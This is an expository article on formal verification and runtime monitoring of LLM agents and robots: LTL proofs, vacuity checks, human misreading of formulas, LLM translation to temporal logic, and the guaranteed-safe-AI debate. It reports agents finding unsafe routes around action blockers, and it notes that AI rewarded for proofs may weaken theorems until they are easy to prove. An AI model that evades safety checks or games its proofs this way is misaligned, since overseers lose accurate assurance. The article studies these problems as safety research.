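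A monitor can get more context by keeping a model of the world. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, try each call on a copy of such a model and execute the call only if the resulting state is acceptable. In one of their scenarios, an agent plans medical flights, and an aircraft with protective medical markings must carry only medical cargo. Granting the marking, planning the route and changing the cargo list may each look harmless, so the system has to combine what it knows about place, time and text. In their simulations, most missions without this safeguard reached a forbidden state, and none with it did. After about four in five refusals, the agent found an acceptable way to proceed. These rates are also measurements, and they depend on the simulated world being accurate.

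### Safe actions and safe tasks

Blocking individual actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of LLM agents. In one, also on τ-bench, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the "verifier tax".

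With Agent-C, by contrast, agents usually completed more tasks within the policy. When Agent-C rejects a call, it immediately has the LLM look for a permitted alternative, which may explain the difference. The scores come from different experiments, so they aren't directly comparable. The evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs independent replication.

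A survey describes runtime monitoring as the most mature form of enforcement. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%, but the guarantees found in the survey cover only single steps or short sequences. No approach in the survey was at once sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements without making the agent less useful. The survey gives the evidence for seven of its nine main claims the lowest standard certainty rating, and each of those seven depends on only one or two studies.

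### Small neural controllers

Verifiers can sometimes prove LTL properties of a neural network itself if the network is small and they have equations for its environment. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, and d is its distance from the wall in metres. Its controller has a single unit, which computes the length of the next move:

u = max(0, 0.5d − 1)

Units of this form, which output zero instead of a negative number, are called ReLUs and are common in neural networks. After the move, the distance is d − u. If d is at most 2, the robot stays where it is. If d is more than 2, the new distance is 0.5d + 1, which is also more than 2. A robot that starts at least 2 metres away therefore satisfies □(d ≥ 2) on every trace. If its sensor may be wrong by up to ε metres, a similar calculation gives □(d ≥ 2 − ε). Both proofs cover all behaviours of the controller in this environment.

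For other LTL formulas, a verifier can divide the distances into ranges and treat each range as one state of an over-approximate model. Suppose the robot starts between 2 and 10 metres away:

| State | Distance after one move | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| far: 6 < d ≤ 10 | more than 4, up to 6 | middle |
| middle: 3 < d ≤ 6 | more than 2.5, up to 4 | middle, near |
| near: 2 ≤ d ≤ 3 | from 2 to 2.5 | near |

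A model checker would reject ◇near for this model because the model can stay in "middle" forever. The rejection is a false alarm. If we split "middle" at 4 metres, every move from the upper part leads to the lower part, and every move from the lower part leads to "near". The refined model satisfies ◇near, so the real robot does too.

The number of cases to check grows quickly with this approach. Dividing each of 12 variables into ten ranges gives 10¹² states. The network adds more cases because each ReLU either outputs zero or doesn't, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations for 300 ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking them individually. In 2017 a solver called Reluplex proved properties of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLUs each. But these properties concerned single decisions, such as which manoeuvre the network recommends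 when another aircraft is in a given region. An LTL property concerns a whole run, and following the same network for 50 decisions would involve 15,000 ReLUs.

Tools that check a network together with its environment often limit the length of the run for this reason. In one benchmark from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, they analyse a quadrotor with 12 state variables over a few seconds of flight. Such a result can show that the quadrotor reaches a certain height within that time, but proving □¬collision over an unlimited flight needs an additional argument, such as the one showing that the robot stays 2 metres from the wall. LLM agents are far beyond what these tools can check, because their networks have billions of parameters and their environment includes customers, whose behaviour nobody has equations for.

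## Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof that the rescue robot satisfies its specification can be free of errors and still mislead the robot's owner. This can happen in four ways:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| someone misreads the formula | After a gas alarm, the robot must stay outside for good. The author writes □(alarm → outside), which lets the robot go back in as soon as the alarm stops. |
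| the formula holds vacuously | The robot satisfies □(found → ◇reported) because it never finds anyone. |
| a proposition doesn't track the facts | "Reported" becomes true when the robot presses "send", even if the message is blank. |
| the model differs from the real system | The model keeps a list of finds, but the real program has room for only one, so a second find overwrites the first. |

A more reliable model checker would not help with any of these, because the proof is correct in all four cases.

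### Formulas that hold vacuously

A formula holds vacuously when some part of it makes no difference to the result. A vacuity check looks for such parts by replacing them one at a time with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and running the model checker again. For □(found → ◇reported), there are two replacements to try:

- Replacing ◇reported with "false" gives □(found → false), which is equivalent to □¬found. A robot that satisfies this never finds anyone, so the requirement to report had no effect.
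- Replacing "found" with "true" gives □◇reported. A robot that satisfies this keeps sending reports forever, whether or not it finds anyone.

The repaired three-state robot satisfies neither new formula, so it doesn't comply vacuously. The trace s0 s1 s2 s0… violates □¬found, and the trace on which the robot searches forever violates □◇reported. The first trace is also useful to a reviewer because it shows the robot finding someone and then reporting them.

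An impossible assumption has a similar effect. If no trace of the model satisfies the assumption, then "assumption → specification" holds for any specification. The verifier can detect this by checking whether the model satisfies ¬assumption. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a mathematical example from a study of AI systems that turn informal statements into formal theorems. One system received the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) and wrote a theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

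Some vacuous results are good news, as when a rule about what to do after a collision holds because the robot never collides with anything. A formula can also pass the vacuity check without showing much, because the check requires only one trace in which the robot finds a survivor. The formula would pass for a robot that detects survivors only in doorways, or for one with a dead camera if the model assumes that the camera works.

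### How well people read and write temporal formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them heard a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They first had 90 students write and answer questions to find common misunderstandings. They then tested three more groups on reading formulas, writing formulas, and deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula. The students had all taken classes that covered LTL, and 22 of the 29 researchers worked at least partly on formal methods.

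| Participants | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The 28% figure comes from only 58 answers, two from each researcher. Still, the sentences they formalised were short and about things like coloured lights, and most policies are harder.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a □, as in the gas alarm example, where the author needed □(alarm → □outside). When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 forgot that "until" requires its second part to happen.

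Another common mistake was to write □red U ¬red. Even specialists can easily make mistakes with the U operator. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but by the usual definition it is true on any trace where the red light is off at the start, because ¬red already holds there.

Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English. In the group of 57, 18 answers fitted a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light goes from off to on, or only that it is on now or will be on later.

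People who approve a specification must work out what it allows, which is harder than reading it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical measurements and time limits to operators like those of LTL. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

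On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications, but wrong more than half the time about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred specifications in English to formulas or decision trees, but the format did not significantly affect their scores, which suggests that the symbols are not the main difficulty.

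Siu and colleagues caution that the task was new to every participant and the stakes were low, so trained reviewers might do better. But they found little evidence that formulas are easy for people to interpret. None of the 25 papers they found making this claim had tested it on people other than their own authors.

### Translation by language models

Language models can now draft the formulas. The table gives the share of English sentences that four recent models translated correctly, meaning that the result is true on exactly the same traces as a reference formula. The first three rows are from *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, which ran each model once. The last is from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026).

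| Sentences | Anthropic model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| commands for a mine rover | Claude Opus 5.5: 97.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 96.2% |
| instructions to visit places, move objects and take photos | Claude Opus 5.5: 91.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 88.5% |
| descriptions of nested formulas | Claude Opus 5.5: 74.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 73.3% |
| descriptions of randomly generated formulas | Claude Opus 4.7: 69.0% | GPT-5.5: 66.8% |

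Bayat and colleagues generated formulas with up to 80 symbols and found that accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and more deeply nested. Few policies need formulas that long or deeply nested, so these models would probably do better on an ordinary rule about refunds.

Some of the measured errors also came from faults in the English sentences. When none of the models translated a sentence correctly, a person reviewed it and rewrote it if necessary. These corrections raised average accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, but the procedure could only raise scores, because nobody reviewed sentences that at least one model had translated as expected.

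Formulas with valid syntax often have the wrong meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model with tools that guide its output wrote valid LTL 92.8% of the time, but only 67.1% of its formulas had the right meaning.

Someone who deploys a robot has no reference formula, or they wouldn't need a translation. They can check the result in other ways:

- **Translate it back.** Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to turn the formula into English and ask the user to confirm it. The rules preserve the formula's structure, so the sentence should have the same meaning. But this relies on the user to spot a mistake, and the participants in the STL experiment did no better with English than with symbols.
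- **Try it on examples.** English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, pair each sentence with one trace that should satisfy the formula and one that should violate it. Two traces seem to be too few. In their warehouse tests, 46.2% of the best system's formulas gave the right verdict on both, although no method identified all of a sentence's propositions correctly in more than 13% of cases.
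- **Compare two candidates.** If two translations differ in meaning, a tool can find a trace that satisfies only one of them. For the gas alarm, this could be a run in which the alarm sounds once, the robot waits outside, and then it goes back in after the alarm stops. An operator can say whether that is acceptable without reading a formula.
- **Ask about ambiguities.** Dantas and colleagues cite a result in which the share of correct LTL translations rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when users could resolve ambiguities.

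### What "harm" and "authorised" stand for

A translator has to get both the temporal structure and the propositions right. English and colleagues tested the two separately. In their search-and-rescue domain, one system translated the structure of every sentence correctly when placeholders stood in for the propositions. But the best method for matching the placeholders to facts in the robot's world got all of them right in only 68.6% of sentences. With all the steps combined, the best system got 54.4% of formulas right.

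Those tests used models that are now old, as did *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where GPT-4o got at most 14.7% of formulas right. GPT-4o's main mistake was using names that didn't match the ones provided, or inventing new ones. Newer models' higher scores don't show that they have solved this problem, because their tests made it easier. In the first three rows of the table above, the models received a list of candidate propositions with each sentence, and Bayat and colleagues replaced the propositions with placeholders.

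Choosing the right name is also the easier part. Somebody still has to decide when the proposition is true, and LTL has no rules for this. The truth of "authorised" comes from the state's label, so a proof of □(pay → authorised) is equally valid under any of these definitions:

- a manager has approved a payment at some point
- a manager has approved this amount for this payee
- someone has used a manager's password to approve the payment

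The first definition allows one approval to cover every later payment, and the third lets a thief authorise payments.

"Harm" is harder because people disagree about what it includes. The formula □¬harm takes seconds to write, but whoever labels the states has to decide what counts as harm. For example, they must decide whether it includes the rescue robot moving rubble that was holding up a wall, or searching the east wing first while someone dies in the west wing. Most of the specification's moral content lies in these decisions. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, similarly argues that you can't prove that your app recognises a bird if you can't formalise what a bird is.

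In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) treat labelling as a separate step. A labelling function takes the inputs and outputs so far and returns the propositions that are now true. For propositions such as "the agent greeted the customer warmly", they use a language model as the labeller, and an LTL monitor then checks the order of events. Even with small models as labellers, this method detected violations at least as well as leading models that judged whole records by themselves. When models judged records by themselves, they became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew.

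A labeller's mistakes can still undermine the result. If the labeller gets each step right with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, it gets every step of a 100-step run right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Designers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing propositions that ordinary software can check, such as "the database contains a manager's approval for this payment". The proof then covers a definite but narrower property, and a person has to judge whether that property is close enough to what "authorised" was supposed to mean.

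### When the model differs from the system

AJPF reduces the gap between model and system by running the agent's actual program, though the person doing the verification still writes the environment by hand. AI has made it much easier to write models of existing programs, but those models can contain errors that are easy to miss.

Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to write a TLA+ model of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. TLA+ is a specification language with temporal operators similar to those of LTL. Claude returned what was essentially the published description of Raft, the algorithm that Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications by leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

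In another case, a model of ZooKeeper kept old votes that the real program overwrites. The model of the rescue robot in the first table has the same fault. It keeps a record of every survivor the robot detects, so a model checker can prove that each detection leads to a report, but the real robot loses the first record when it detects a second survivor.

Running the model and the program on the same randomly generated inputs and comparing the results can expose such differences. If an input contained two finds in a row, the robot's model would send two reports and the real program would send one. Since this is testing, it can't prove that the model matches the program.

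For stronger evidence, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code mechanically, according to a precise definition of the programming language. Correcting a mistake in a translation rule fixes every translation that uses the rule, whereas a mistake in AI-written models has to be fixed separately in each one.

Neither method covers the robot's motors or the building around it. For those, engineers can compare recordings of field trials with the model. Any recorded run that the model can't produce shows that the model leaves something out.

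### The dispute over formal guarantees for AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that high-stakes AI systems should come with formal guarantees. It proposes combining a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Its main argument is that testing has limits, which matter most when a single failure could be catastrophic.

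Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. He accepts that formal verification works for many properties of software. But the AI threats that worry people most, such as the creation of a new pathogen, involve human bodies and societies, and nobody has models or measurements of these good enough to support a strong guarantee.

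Advocates can reply that a world model needn't be exact. It can be over-approximate, meaning that it allows for more than will really happen, or it can give probabilities. Operators can also stop the system if events depart from the model. For the rescue robot, an engineer could assume that any wall may fall at any time, and then prove that the robot never stands near one, without having to predict how a particular wall will fall.

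The critic replies that such a cautious assumption would probably keep the robot out of every damaged building. To let the robot work, the engineer would need a narrower assumption, such as "a wall without cracks will stand for another hour". The evidence for this claim about walls has to come from tests and experience.

Dickson therefore seems right that a proof can't remove this kind of uncertainty. But the proof has some value because it shows which claims about the world the engineers need to test.

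The debate changed when AI systems began to write proofs cheaply. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had formalised some of the company's code from a couple of short prompts. The work led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. This helps the advocates, since cost used to be a major obstacle. For example, the proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, followed years of expert work on its specification.

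Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but Dantas and colleagues also call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems.

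Making proofs easier to produce can also make the problem worse. An AI system that developers reward for finishing proofs may learn to weaken the theorem until it is easy to prove. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by language models. People would have to catch the rest, but participants in the STL experiment tended to approve faulty specifications.

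Proving a short property of the whole system can reduce how much people have to review. For the two rescue robots, the property could be "whenever the searcher finds someone, that person is eventually free". If an internal specification, such as the format of the robots' messages, contains a mistake, either the overall proof fails or the mistake doesn't affect the property. People then need to review only the property and the assumptions about the world. This works well when someone at the site can check whether a person is free. If the property were □¬harm, the reviewers would still have to agree on what counts as harm.
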